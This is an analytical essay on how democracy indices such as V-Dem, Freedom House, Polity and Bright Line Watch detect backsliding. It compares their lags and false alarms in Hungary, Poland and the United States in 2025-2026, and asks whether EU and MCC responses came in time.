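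$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times1.8^5\approx4.7,\qquad \frac{4.7}{1+4.7}\approx82\%$$

If the court decides three important cases a year, this takes about 20 months. A coder who gave more weight to how the judges got their seats, and so started at 60%, would need only two rulings. These numbers are invented. A clever government might lengthen the wait by letting its judges rule against it now and then. Publishing the scores more often wouldn't shorten this part of the delay, because the coder would still have to wait for evidence.

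### Averages and category borders

Averaging makes a fall look smaller and take longer to notice. Suppose the government of the invented country weakens the courts, so that judicial constraints fall by 0.08 a year while everything else holds steady. An alarm set to go off once a score has fallen by 0.05 would go off in the first year if it tracked judicial constraints. The Liberal Democracy Index would fall by only about 0.018 a year, so an alarm tracking that index would not go off until the third year.

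The delay is probably worst where courts matter most. Scheppele observes that countries with a single parliamentary chamber, such as Hungary and Israel, are especially vulnerable to attacks on their judiciaries because their separation of powers depends mostly on the courts. V-Dem's liberal component nevertheless gives judicial constraints the same one-third weight in Hungary as in the United States.

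Categories add another delay, because a country's score can worsen a lot before its category changes. Freedom House's separate report on 29 post-communist countries, *Nations in Transit*, averages seven ratings into a score. In the 2010s the scale ran from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), and every country below 3.00 counted as a consolidated democracy. Hungary's score worsened from 2.39 in the 2010 edition to 2.96 in the 2014 edition, but its label stayed the same. It became a semi-consolidated democracy in 2015, when its score reached 3.18, after most of the decline since 2010 had already happened.

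Our World in Data's *The ‘Regimes of the World’ data* explains that in V-Dem's categories, a liberal democracy must have transparent laws, access to justice for both men and women, and broadly liberal features overall. A country that fails any one of these conditions becomes an electoral democracy, so a low score on one of them can change the label even if the overall score has barely moved. Independent courts are not a separate condition, so a government that packs the constitutional court but leaves ordinary people's access to justice alone affects the label mainly through the overall score.

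### What readers could have known at the time

A data vintage is the dataset as published on a given date, before later revisions of past scores. Checking when a warning was visible in an index requires the vintages available at the time, partly because of hindsight bias and partly because some of a year's scores did not exist until much later. The table lists six steps, each with the first *Nations in Transit* edition and the first public V-Dem data that covered it.

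| Step | Date | *Nations in Transit* | V-Dem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary: the ruling party fills a new Media Council | 2010 | June 2011 (2.39 to 2.61) | January 2016 |
| Hungary: the Constitutional Court loses powers and gains four seats | 2011 | June 2012 (2.61 to 2.86) | January 2016 |
| Hungary: judges have to retire at 62 instead of 70 | January 2012 | June 2013 (2.86 to 2.89) | January 2016 |
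| Poland: parliament names judges to seats on the Constitutional Tribunal that already had occupants | December 2015 | April 2016 (2.21 to 2.32) | Spring 2017 at the latest |
| Poland: a minister gains the power to appoint the heads of public television and radio | January 2016 | April 2017 (2.32 to 2.57) | Spring 2017 |
| Poland: a law lowers the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 | December 2017 | April 2018 (2.57 to 2.89) | April 2018 |

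The changes in score reflect everything that happened in the year, so they don't measure the effect of a single law. The smallest change came in the edition that covered the forced retirement of Hungary's judges. It may have been fair, even though it looks like an oversight. The Constitutional Court struck down the retirement law in July 2012, a sign that it could still resist the government, although many of the judges never got their old positions back.

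The first fall is also hard to date. Euromaidan Press' *Democracy continues to degenerate in CEE and Eurasia*, an account of the 2018 edition, reports that Hungary had been declining for ten years by then. The decline therefore began around 2008, two years before Viktor Orbán won his two-thirds majority. His laws can't have caused the early falls, and a reader in 2009 would have had no reason to see them as the start of a long decline.

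V-Dem's five-year lag for Hungary arose because the project was new. Its coders rated the years up to 2012 between March 2012 and the autumn of 2013, but V-Dem kept its first four releases internal and offered no data for public download until 4 January 2016. The update released in March 2015 covered only 54 countries, and the one released in March 2016 covered 76. The first update to cover almost every country came in the spring of 2017.

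Both partial updates seem to have left out Hungary. In September 2016 V-Dem published a country report, Gabriel (2016), *Hungary*, whose data stop at 2012. It described Hungarian democracy as declining "slowly and marginally" and the country as "credibly democratic now". Gabriel did write that individual legal changes removed important checks, noting that every member of the new Media Council belonged to the ruling party and that the 2011 constitution let the ruling party choose the president of the Constitutional Court. But her scores were almost four years old, and *Nations in Transit* had moved Hungary out of its top category 15 months earlier.

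By the spring of 2017, Freedom House was warning about both Hungary and Poland. Schenkkan (2017), in *Nations in Transit 2017*, reported that Hungary now had the lowest ranking in Central Europe and that Poland had received its worst score ever. According to The Malta Independent's *Watchdog report Breakdown of democracy in Poland Hungary* (2017), Freedom House described a "spectacular breakdown of democracy" and cited attacks on constitutional courts and the conversion of public media into propaganda outlets. V-Dem, in its annual report that year, quoted by Democracy Without Borders, considered alarm about a global demise of democracy unwarranted because the world average was still close to its record high. Both assessments could be correct, because a world average reveals very little about two medium-sized countries, but someone who read only V-Dem's headline could have been reassured.

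The next year the two organisations were much closer. Freedom House's *Nations in Transit 2018* (2018) recorded the second-largest overall decline in the project's history for Poland and attributed it partly to the government's takeover of the judicial system. Poland's score of 2.89 still made it a consolidated democracy. V-Dem's *Democracy for All?* (2018) came with scores for 2017. According to Business Recorder, it counted Hungary and Poland among the countries that had slipped from liberal to electoral democracy over the past decade.

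The later changes of label came within fifteen months. In February 2019 *Freedom in the World*, Freedom House's main index, moved Hungary from free to partly free. In March 2020 V-Dem reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy. Two months later *Nations in Transit* classified it as a hybrid regime, the category between democracy and authoritarianism, and finally stopped classifying Poland as a consolidated democracy. Benaidja and Bakchiche (2026), in *Why Does Backsliding Depth Vary?*, treat the gap between the two countries as a puzzle, because both had right-wing populist governments, belonged to the European Union and started from similar levels of democracy.

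Polity never moved. It gave Hungary and Poland its highest score, 10, every year through 2018.

### Which index warned first

The best-known comparison of the three indices, Rohlfing and Wind's *Death by a thousand cuts* (2022), found a different order. It concluded that V-Dem gave the first warning of serious backsliding in Hungary and Poland, while Polity still classified both as full democracies. The order matters to Rohlfing and Wind because the European Union has used Freedom House's data to monitor its members.

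The explanation given for Polity's failure is convincing. Polity mainly measures formal institutions. It doesn't score the rule of law or press freedom, because it treats them as means to democracy or signs of it. A government that replaces judges through a valid law, or whose friends buy a critical newspaper, leaves the formal institutions in place. Polity had no annual scores after 2018, so it is a bit unfair to say that it "still" rated both countries as full democracies in 2022. But by 2018 Orbán had governed Hungary for eight years and had rewritten the constitution, which was surely enough time for an index that rates constraints on the executive to register the change.

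Rohlfing and Wind's criticisms of Freedom House are mostly about *Nations in Transit*, which averages its ratings without requiring a minimum on any of them, so good elections can make up for courts that aren't independent. Its consolidated category also covers twice as wide a range of scores as each of the others. V-Dem, by contrast, has many narrow indicators that users can check one by one, and early attacks on courts or the media tend to show up in only a few of them.

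These differences don't explain the delay very well. Splitting the wide category in the middle, at 2.00, would have changed nothing for Hungary or Poland, because both were already in its lower half when their governments took office. Freedom House also publishes its seven ratings separately, so readers could learn about the Polish courts without relying on the average. In 2018 it pointed out that Poland had the largest declines in individual ratings.

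The larger problem is that Rohlfing and Wind compared the three series from 2005 to 2020 using the datasets available when they wrote. Those datasets list V-Dem's falling scores under the years that coders were describing, rather than the years when readers first saw them. V-Dem could not have warned the public about Hungary in 2011, because it had not yet released any data for download. Freedom House had already published scores by then, and Hungary's was falling.

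Their finding holds up better for Poland. V-Dem had placed the country in a lower category by spring 2018, two years before *Nations in Transit* did. The Polish case also better reflects how V-Dem performs now, because V-Dem now updates every country each March, so its five-year lag won't recur. A fair reading is that V-Dem's design is more sensitive to autocratic legalism than Polity's and probably somewhat more sensitive than Freedom House's labels, but that Freedom House gave the earlier public warning about Hungary.

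### Mistaking a setback for a trend

A sensitive index also reacts to isolated changes that don't lead to further decline. Rohlfing and Wind raise this objection to V-Dem, warning against treating every setback as part of a continuous decline. They would like V-Dem to explain how it separates such changes from the start of autocratization. One of their examples of a change that may mean little is a lower retirement age for judges. The governments of Hungary and Poland both used this measure to remove judges they didn't control, but another country might adopt it to make room for younger ones. Knowing how many judges have to leave at once and who picks their successors helps show which purpose a law serves.

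V-Dem's 2018 report allows a partial test of whether a downgrade warns of autocratic legalism. It listed Hungary, Poland, Lithuania and Slovakia as European Union members that had slipped from liberal to electoral democracy. The Lithuanian and Slovak governments were not remaking their constitutional courts in the way the Hungarian and Polish governments had. Their downgrades may still have been accurate descriptions, and Slovakia had serious problems with corruption and the safety of journalists. But someone who took the downgrades as a warning of autocratic legalism would have been right about Hungary and Poland and wrong, at least at that point, about Lithuania and Slovakia.

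Watching individual indicators instead of categories gives earlier warnings but many more false alarms. V-Dem's five indicators of judicial constraints alone, tracked in 179 countries, make 895 series to watch. If each series has a 2% chance per year of falling sharply through noise alone, there will be about 18 false alarms a year, probably more than the number of governments that start capturing their courts each year.

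There are two simple ways to cut that number. One is to wait for a second year of decline in the same indicator. If the errors are independent from year to year, false alarms drop to about one every three years, but each genuine warning comes a year later. The other is to require that at least two of a country's five indicators fall in the same year. That leaves about two false alarms every three years and costs no extra time:

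$$179\times\left(1-0.98^5-5\times0.02\times0.98^4\right)\approx0.7\ \text{per year}$$

The true figures would be higher under both rules because a coder who is wrong about a country one year may well be wrong about it the next. The same people also often answer several of the five questions, so one person's mistake can lower several indicators at once.

Looking for simultaneous falls in several indicators fits Scheppele's description better than waiting does. She tells people to suspect a leader who makes a concerted and sustained attack on the institutions meant to check him. A concerted attack should affect more than one indicator. In Hungary, the government changed the media regulator, the Constitutional Court and the judges' retirement age within about two years.

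The rule also avoids the need to judge each measure by itself, which would be impractical. From case studies of elected governments that undermined democracy between 1990 and 2023, van Lit and van Ham compiled more than 400 distinct autocratic actions. No annual questionnaire can ask about all of them, and a coder who checked for them one at a time would probably find a few in almost any democracy. But the rule works only if the government attacks on several fronts. A government that takes over only the audit office and leaves the courts and the press alone would not trigger it.

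## The United States in 2025 and 2026 on several instruments

The United States is a good case for comparing the methods of several organisations because they all rated it over the same period. Three of V-Dem's five indicators for American courts fell substantially in 2025, so an alarm that requires two simultaneous falls would have gone off. V-Dem published those scores on 17 March 2026, almost 14 months after Donald Trump began his second term. Bright Line Watch's political scientists had already lowered their ratings of the country sharply in February 2025.

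### How far each score fell

The table compares ratings from before Trump's return with those for 2025. The expert figures come from Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026).

| Instrument | Before | After | Fall as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | 3% |
| Bright Line Watch, experts | 67 (November 2024) | 58 (December 2025 to January 2026) | 9% |
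| V-Dem, Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 (2024) | 0.74 (2025) | 10% |
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) | 18% |

Much of the spread comes from what each organisation counts. Bright Line Watch asks its experts for one overall rating from 0 to 100, so each expert decides what matters most. V-Dem's formula gives heavy weight to free expression and limits on the executive, whereas a collapse of congressional oversight might lower a country's Freedom House score by only a few points out of 100.

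The falls look more alike when each is compared with its instrument's own history. According to Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), the American score was 93 in 2005 and took 19 years to fall nine points, about half a point a year. It then fell three points in 2025, roughly six times the usual pace, so a three-point fall on this scale is probably not trivial. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, or 0.03 a year, and its fall in 2025 was also six times as fast. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* uses 23 surveys as a baseline, and the experts' average had stayed between 60 and 70 in all of them.

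Polity no longer publishes regular annual scores, but in 2025 its makers announced that the United States had dropped eight points on their 21-point scale and no longer counted as a democracy. Polity's odd score for the United States in 2020 is a reason to give this rating less weight than the others.

### What fell inside V-Dem's index

In *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the steepest fall was in legislative constraints on the executive, from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025. On a scale from 0 to 4, the score for investigations by the legislature fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, and the score for executive oversight fell from 3.2 to 1.4, or from "likely" to near "unlikely".

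Nord and colleagues say both questions are about Congress, but the second is about bodies outside the legislature. The fall in its score probably has more to do with the inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. Trump fired the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies, most of them on a single night in January 2025.

The courts held up better. The score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84, and both the high court's independence and the government's compliance with rulings declined. Federal judges blocked many provisions of an executive order on elections, and four ruled against orders that punished law firms for representing Trump's opponents. Of the four steps of correction, noticing and investigating weakened much more than deciding.

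Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The worst declines were in government censorship, harassment of journalists and how critical the media are of the government. This was a smaller drop than the legislature's, but it did more to lower the Liberal Democracy Index, as a rough calculation with V-Dem's formula shows. Suppose that the score for equality before the law and individual liberty, 0.94 in 2023, was still 0.94 in 2024. The liberal component was then 0.90, and the fall in the electoral score from 0.84 to 0.74 would by itself have lowered the total by

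$$\left(0.84^{1.585}-0.74^{1.585}\right)\times\left(0.25+0.5\times0.90\right)\approx0.10$$

Almost all of that comes from freedom of expression, because freedom of association fell only from 0.94 to 0.91 and the other electoral parts did not change. The legislature's decline alone would have lowered the total by about 0.05, and the courts' decline alone by about 0.01.

V-Dem's election scores could not have changed in 2025, whatever the government did, because V-Dem repeats them until the next election. Nord and colleagues explain this rule, but their statement that the electoral components "remain stable" for now makes a missing measurement sound like a finding. During 2025 the Justice Department demanded voter lists from nearly every state, and it later sued 24 that refused. V-Dem's coders had no election-specific question under which to record this. They will next assess American elections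 for the 2026 scores, which V-Dem should publish in March 2027.

### Two accounts of the same data

The *Democracy Report* and V-Dem's steering committee describe the same numbers differently. The report, by Nord and colleagues, says that American democracy is back at its 1965 level and that the speed of its dismantling is "unprecedented in modern history". The steering committee places the scores "in the range of its historical scores in the 1960s and 70s".

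The committee's wording fits the uncertainty better, because the 68% interval for the 2025 score, 0.51 to 0.62, is too wide to match the score to a single past year. The country's score at the end of Trump's first term, 0.73, matched its 1976 score, so the upper end of the interval probably corresponds to a year between 1965 and 1976. Nord and colleagues show intervals as shading on their graph but mostly use single figures in the text.

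The two accounts of the decline's speed are compatible. The committee agrees that this was by far the largest one-year American drop since 1789, and about three times the second-largest drop anywhere in 2025. It also found larger drops in 36 of 25,464 yearly observations worldwide. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded, and many of the others were presumably coups or occupations too. Nord and colleagues compare Trump with elected leaders. By their count, a decline of this size took Viktor Orbán more than four years, Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia eight, and Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey about ten. Calling the American decline "unprecedented" is therefore defensible only in comparison with declines under other elected leaders.

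In a commentary added to the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object to inflated language and a lack of attention to uncertainty. They stand by the data and object mainly to the report's account of global change. The world average of the Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. They mostly agree with the report on the United States, whose decline they call "the big story".

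In the report, Nord and colleagues also link the fall in free expression to particular lawsuits and threats. This explanation is plausible, but it is their own interpretation and doesn't come from the data, because V-Dem's coders submit scores without published reasons.

### Three dates

The evidence available on whether American oversight was weakening varied greatly depending on when a reader looked. Bright Line Watch lists each survey's release date, which is sometimes well after the experts answered.

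| Survey of experts | Average rating | Published |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 | December 2024 |
| February 2025 | 55 | February 2025 |
| April 2025 | 53 | April 2025 |
| September 2025 | 54 | October 2025 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 58 | March 2026 |
| February to March 2026 | 57 | March 2026 |
| July 2026 | 60 | August 2026 |

In March 2025, only Bright Line Watch had data on the new administration. It showed a 12-point fall, but readers could not tell whether this was a lasting change or temporary alarm. The annual indices showed no sign of trouble. Freedom House's score of 84 described 2024, as did V-Dem's newest scores, which still classed the United States as a liberal democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit had just given the country 7.85 out of 10, the same as a year earlier.

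Little more evidence was available by December 2025. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025), which reported the latest survey, showed ratings lower than before Trump's return but no longer changing measurably. Reporters Without Borders had moved the United States from 55th to 57th in May, too early to cover most of the year, and the World Justice Project had moved it from 26th to 27th in October. Rankings are a poor gauge of sudden damage because a country's place also depends on how other countries' scores change.

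The experts' ratings were already recovering that winter, but readers learned of it about two months late. Bright Line Watch's survey overlapped with an American military strike in Venezuela on 3 January and the deployment of up to 2,000 more federal personnel to Minnesota on 6 January, so the group ran a second survey rather than publish results that might be out of date. This was a reasonable precaution, but the averages in the two surveys were almost the same.

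In March 2026, V-Dem announced its record drop, Freedom House published its score of 81, and Bright Line Watch reported ratings three or four points higher than in September. These results can all be true because V-Dem compared 2025 with 2024, while Bright Line Watch's surveys showed changes within 2025. Experts lowered their ratings in the first months of the year and raised them a little by the end. An annual score cannot distinguish a country that declined early in the year and then steadied from one that was still declining in December.

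Six months later, *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) reported that International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, had rated American democracy at its lowest in 50 years of measurement. A month earlier, Bright Line Watch had published its highest rating of Trump's second term. International IDEA's yearly reports describe the previous calendar year, so the "new low" was again a delayed report on 2025.

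### Party and the ratings

Some critics argue that academics, most of whom are Democrats, rate the country lower because they dislike President Trump. Such a bias would produce a sudden drop in ratings when he took office, and Bright Line Watch recorded one.

Partisan bias among Bright Line Watch's experts could explain part of the drop in their ratings, but probably not most of it. The ratings stayed between 60 and 70 through Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency. Even if partisan bias caused all of that variation, it accounted for at most 10 points, and the fall to April 2025 was 14. When asked to forecast the rating for 2032, the experts expected 72 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if the winner has his endorsement. The forecasts for a Democrat and a Republican without Trump's endorsement differ by only five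 points, while those for a Republican with and without it differ by 18. These answers can't rule out that the experts are biased against Trump personally.

In July 2026 the experts' average rating of 60 was also closer to that of Republican voters (59) than to that of Democratic voters (50). The change since the survey of February and March is less reassuring, because the experts' average rose by three points and the Democrats' by five, while the Republicans' fell by five. V-Dem's American coders probably come largely from the same profession as Bright Line Watch's experts, so the two groups' agreement that democracy declined isn't independent confirmation.

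The public's overall average is nearly useless as a warning sign. It was 52 in July, statistically unchanged since the February and March survey, because opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans cancelled out.

The July survey also shows how memory can distort ratings. Democrats now give American democracy in 2024 a 52, although Democrats surveyed that year gave it a 62. They now rate 2020, during Trump's first term, at 60, up from 52 at the time. Democrats' current rating is two points below the 2024 rating they remember, but 12 points below the one given that year. These are ordinary voters, and experts may remember better.

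### What the partial rebound means

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the experts' average recovered seven of the 14 points it had lost. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole recovery. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two surveys of 568 experts each has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The rise from 57 to 60 is then about two and a half standard errors, while the changes from 53 to 54 and from 58 to 57 could easily be noise.

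The recovery might mean that American institutions had begun to correct the damage, or that the experts overreacted at first. Experts who rated the country in April 2025 had to judge actions whose consequences were still unknown, and may have lowered their ratings because they feared what would follow, such as open defiance of the Supreme Court. If the worst didn't happen, they would raise their ratings even if nobody had repaired anything. Bright Line Watch has found that its experts are too pessimistic when they forecast bad events, which makes an initial overreaction more plausible.

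Later evidence gave the early alarm some support. V-Dem's coders, who could look back over the whole year, still recorded a historic decline. In February and March 2026, Bright Line Watch and a project at UCLA's law school surveyed federal judges, lawyers and law professors. These respondents saw a significant erosion of the rule of law, and generally a more severe one than the public did.

Evidence of actual repair is mixed. Courts stopped some of the administration's actions. The Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs in early 2026, but Trump then imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down the protections that had kept presidents from firing the heads of independent agencies at will. At least three in four experts saw that ruling as a threat to democracy, yet their average rating rose, so the rebound can't mean that they thought oversight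 institutions had regained their strength.

Their other answers in July suggest that they trusted elections much more than the checks on power between elections. About 82% were confident that votes nationwide would be counted as voters intended. Only 3% thought the country had strong checks on those in power, while 55% called the checks moderate and 41% said that the checks were weak and the elections were tilted. The rebound seems to have come partly because the worst fears of early 2025 had eased and partly because they expected voters to correct some of what Congress had not.

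Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed 492 political scientists between 3 and 17 October and again described a partial rebound, but also growing concern that the federal government might interfere with the vote. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), published the day before the election, described a tilted playing field, citing aggressive gerrymandering, error-prone citizenship checks and armed agents questioning voters. Three days after the vote, with some races still undecided, Langfitt's *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (2026) reported that political scientists counted democracy among the winners. As in Hungary, an election can go well even under unfair conditions, so a good outcome does not show that the conditions were fair.

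A sound election also doesn't restore other checks on the executive, such as inspectors general. In its new quarterly tracker, which covers July to mid-October 2026, Freedom House gives its worst status, "serious concern", to government accountability and freedom of the media, and the milder "under pressure" to elections. If the Congress that convenes in January 2027 starts investigating the executive again, Freedom House could report the change within months. The change would first affect V-Dem's scores for 2027, which are due in March 2028.

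## How early a warning must come to be useful

A year's earlier notice, such as Freedom House's tracker may give over V-Dem's scores, is valuable only if someone can use it. A warning is early enough if people can act on it while the institutions they need for acting still work. Let $L$ be the detection lag, $R$ the response time (from the warning until a response takes effect) and $W$ the window, meaning the time from the damaging event until someone has disabled the institutions that the response needs. The condition is then

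$$L+R<W$$

South Korea's president declared martial law openly in December 2024, so $L$ was close to zero and nobody needed an index to notice it. $R$ was about three hours. Indices can help more with slow declines, where the window lasts years and each step looks minor.

The time left to act on a warning also depends on the response, because a lawsuit needs an independent judge and an election campaign needs an honest count. If a government captures the courts in its second year and the election authority in its eighth, its opponents have until the second year to sue and until the eighth to campaign.

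### How long a declining democracy has

The best evidence on the window for a useful warning comes from the Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset, which uses V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, sets out its rules. A decline starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year and counts as an episode once the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score stops changing for five years, rises by at least 0.03 in one year, or regains 0.10 over five years.

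Suppose a country scores 0.80 in 2020 and then 0.78, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.69 over the next four years. The decline qualifies as an episode only with the 2024 score, which V-Dem publishes in March 2025, but the dataset then dates its start to 2021. If the score had stopped falling at 0.72, the dataset would contain no episode.

Under these rules, democracy has broken down when a country drops into one of V-Dem's two autocratic categories and then abolishes multiparty elections, holds an unfair one, or stays autocratic for five years. Maerz and colleagues found 96 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Of the 84 with a known outcome, 65 (77%) ended in breakdown. A 2025 policy brief from the V-Dem Institute puts the breakdown rate since 1994 at 84% (41 of 49). Another 15 declines were still under way, so the final rate for all 64 will be between 64% and 88%.

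These rates apply only to declines that reached 0.10, and many smaller ones stop before that, so the four in five chance of collapse doesn't apply to a democracy whose score has just started to fall. A democracy that survives one decline can also decline again. The policy brief, from January 2025, listed the United States among recent democracies that had avoided breakdown, and 14 months later Nord and colleagues listed it as a new case of decline.

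Four of the ten largest current declines that followed a period of stability have turned democracies into autocracies. The table's dates come from Nord and colleagues, with one year added to each start date because they list the last year before the decline.

| Country | First year of decline | Electoral autocracy since | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2010 | 2018 | 8 |
| India | 2009 | 2017 | 8 |
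| Serbia | 2010 | 2014 | 4 |
| Mexico | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |

Four to eight years is a reasonable first estimate of the time in which a warning can still help when an elected government dismantles democracy step by step. The estimate is based on only four countries, and a military coup can end the chance to act in a day.

In the recoveries that the V-Dem Institute counted, the decline stopped after four years on average and turned around after six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down regained its old level after a decline of more than ten years. The institute concludes that acting early is critical. That is probably right, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because an unpopular or incompetent leader may fall early whatever opponents do, and long declines are by definition those that nobody stopped early.

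Better support comes from *Democratic resilience in the twenty-first century*, a study of 103 democracies since 2000, which found that the capacity for resilience helps a democracy avoid serious losses and breakdown but doesn't help it recover afterwards. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020) found that once a decline is under way, democracies are more likely to survive if they have lasting judicial constraints on the executive, a long democratic history and democratic neighbours. Of these three, a government can change only the judicial constraints. It may therefore be too late for many responses once the courts can no longer constrain the executive, well before the country's category changes.

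The dataset's own rules detect decline too slowly for the shorter windows. Nord and colleagues identified ten new declines in March 2026, and the median decline had begun about three years earlier. Croatia's had begun in 2013. When the window is four years, as in Serbia and Mexico, a three-year detection lag leaves one year to respond. Nord and colleagues set a high threshold to avoid mistaking noise for decline, but they also publish a watchlist of countries close to it. Four of the ten countries had been on the watchlist a year earlier and two more had been "near misses", but the United States was in neither group.

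### Whether breakdown can be undone

Late warnings would be much less of a problem if countries usually recovered from a democratic breakdown. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, are fairly optimistic about this. They studied declines that a closely linked recovery later reversed. Of the 44 that started in democracies, 39 led to a democratic breakdown before the recovery, and almost all of those 39 ended in a return to democracy. They even call reversed declines "false positives" because no stable autocracy followed. That term is misleading for anyone deciding whether to sound an alarm, because a warning is correct if the country loses its democracy for five years, even if it later recovers.

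The recoveries have also been fragile. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) looks at countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back after 1994. Only Mali and Malawi held their regained level for five years, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) counts 25 countries with gradual backsliding since 1990. Four regained their original score, and only Sri Lanka kept it for more than five years. Bianchi and colleagues, however, cite Sri Lanka as an example of failure, because the president elected to restore its institutions set off a constitutional crisis in 2018 by dismissing the prime minister.

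The two studies disagree about Sri Lanka partly because they count different things. Bianchi and colleagues count only cases in which democracy fully broke down and then returned. Somer and McCoy require at least five years of continuous decline. They also exclude falls of more than 0.084 a year on the Liberal Democracy Index, which they consider too fast to be backsliding. By that rule, the American fall of 0.18 in 2025 was closer to a coup than to backsliding. Both studies still find that lasting recoveries are rare.

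Bianchi and colleagues explain this mainly by what the old government leaves behind. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro's government added 438 military personnel to senior government posts. In Poland, a president friendly to the old government and its loyalists on the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the new government's reforms after 2023. Dismissing such people lawfully takes years, and a new government that breaks the law to remove them weakens the rules it wants to restore. New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won in 2021 on a promise of lawful government, but later restricted the opposition and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law.

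### The European Union's response to Hungary and Poland

Hungary's ruling party filled the new Media Council in October 2010, and the first *Nations in Transit* edition to cover this came out in June 2011, so $L$ was about 0.7 years. The European Union first withheld money from Hungary over the rule of law on 15 December 2022, when the other governments froze about €6.3 billion. That makes $R$ about 11.5 years. If the window closed when Hungary became an electoral autocracy in 2018, $W$ was about eight years, and

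$$0.7+11.5=12.2>8$$

A perfect index published on the day of the damage would have saved eight months, but the response would still have come more than three years too late.

Most of the delay came from the lack of a usable sanction. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows governments to suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other members agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the union's values. When the Law and Justice party took office in Poland in November 2015, Hungary gained an ally that could block such a finding. The other governments therefore had only about five years in which they could have used this sanction against Hungary. The European Parliament started the procedure in September 2018, almost three years after that period ended.

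In December 2020 the EU adopted a regulation that lets a large majority of governments, rather than all of them, suspend funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. Hungary and Poland challenged it in court and lost, and the EU first suspended funds under it two years after adopting it. Had the regulation existed in 2011 and taken as long to apply, the EU would have frozen the money in mid-2013, with $L+R$ at 2.7 years. This scenario is plausible because the EU could already suspend funds over budget deficits. It suspended €495 million of Hungary's funds on those grounds in March 2012 and lifted the suspension three months later, after Hungary changed its budget. It is harder to say whether a freeze in 2013 would have protected the courts, since Orbán stayed in office for more than three years after the actual freeze, until voters removed him.

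Rohlfing and Wind put more blame on measurement. They argue that when a country counts as autocratic on one index but not on another, action becomes easy to politicise and national leaders prefer to do nothing. They note that attacks on critical Hungarian organisations had been common since 2013, but the EU acted only after a much more visible law against them. Clearer scores might have made inaction more embarrassing.

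Poland's case is evidence that measurement is not the main obstacle to a timely response. The European Commission opened a formal rule-of-law dialogue with the Polish government on 13 January 2016, within weeks of the takeover of the Constitutional Tribunal and three months before the first *Nations in Transit* edition that covered the takeover. The first financial penalty over the courts came in October 2021, five years and nine months after the dialogue opened, when the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping its disciplinary system for judges.

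A narrower response from the same court can be much faster. In July 2018 Poland's lower retirement age forced out a group of Supreme Court judges. In October the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the measure while the case continued, and by the end of the year Poland had reinstated the judges. Hungary had done much the same to its judges in 2012. The court ruled about four months after the first forced retirements there, but many of the judges never returned to their posts. Reinstating a dismissed judge becomes harder once a successor takes the seat.

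### When a score triggers the decision

Deciding in advance what will happen when a score falls can shorten $R$. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency that gives large grants to poorer countries, came close to doing this. Under its rules in the early 2020s, a country had to pass at least half of 20 indicators to qualify. It also had to pass the corruption indicator and, on Freedom House's scales, score more than 17 of 40 points for political rights or more than 25 of 60 for civil liberties. But the agency's board made the final choice and could depart from the scores.

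The rule defined a failing score, but it was slow. MCC usually published its scorecards in November, using the Freedom House edition from earlier that year, which described the year before. The board then chose countries in December. An attack on the courts in January 2022 could not affect eligibility until December 2023, 23 months later. The limits were also low. Hungary was too rich for these grants, but even under Orbán its scores never fell to either limit. A rule like this can keep aid from established autocracies, but it is poorly suited to detecting the early stages of decline.

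MCC acted faster when it used its own judgement. After Nicaragua's disputed local elections of November 2008, it suspended new payments within about a month, and in June 2009 it cancelled about $62 million of its grant. That was quick enough by almost any estimate of the window, but President Daniel Ortega went on to abolish term limits and shut down the opposition. Nicaragua's score on the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by 0.35 since 2008. A response has to be strong as well as early, and losing $62 million apparently mattered much less to Ortega than staying in power.

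### What false alarms cost

A more sensitive alarm reduces $L$ but also goes off more often without cause. Suppose, for illustration, that democracy starts to decline in nine of 180 countries each year, and that an alarm catches 80% of these declines but also goes off in 10% of the other 171 countries. Each year it gives about seven true alarms ($0.8\times9$) and 17 false ones ($0.1\times171$), so only about 30% of its alarms are true, even though it seems fairly accurate.

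Nine a year is probably too high for a long-run average. Nord and colleagues cite a count of 105 declines in the past 25 years, or 4.2 a year. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Freedom House's ratings show 23 countries becoming less free between 2013 and 2024, about 2.1 a year. The table gives results for the same alarm at all three rates.

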